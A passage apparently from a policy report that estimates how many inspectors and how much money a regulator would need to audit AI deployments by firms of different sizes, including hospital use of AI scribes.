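Customers' own checking isn't in the budget either. For one customer, Cleveland Clinic, checking medical notes costs an estimated $3.3 million, which is 80% of Firm C's total verification spending in the table.

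### How many inspectors would it take?

If an inspection takes one person five days and an inspector works 220 days a year, Firm C needs about seven inspectors. Firm B needs nearly as many, and Firm A needs one for less than half the year. Inspecting all of Firm C's customers would take almost 23,000 inspectors.

The total for a whole country depends more on the number of firms than on the number of customers. Here is what the base budget implies for an invented industry:

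| Firms | Inspectors | Annual cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| 15 like Firm C | 102 | $62 million |
| 1,000 like Firm B | 6,600 | $2.0 billion |
| 10,000 like Firm A | 4,500 | $1.5 billion |

The leading developers have three-quarters of the customers but account for less than 2% of the money and 1% of the inspectors. Sampling within each firm keeps Firm C's costs low but does little to reduce those of the 10,000 small firms.

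A regulator could also examine a random sample of 300 of the 10,000 small firms, which would cost about $44 million and take about 140 inspectors. The sample would show whether violations were common among small firms, but each firm would have only a 3% chance of being examined. The regulator would still need to examine every small firm whose product could seriously hurt people.

Most of these inspectors wouldn't need the skills of METR's researchers. Someone who checks how a hospital uses an AI scribe has to understand medical records and recognise when a physician is approving notes too quickly. Hospitals and the organisations that inspect them already employ people who can do that, and these people would need far less training to start than someone who tests whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks.
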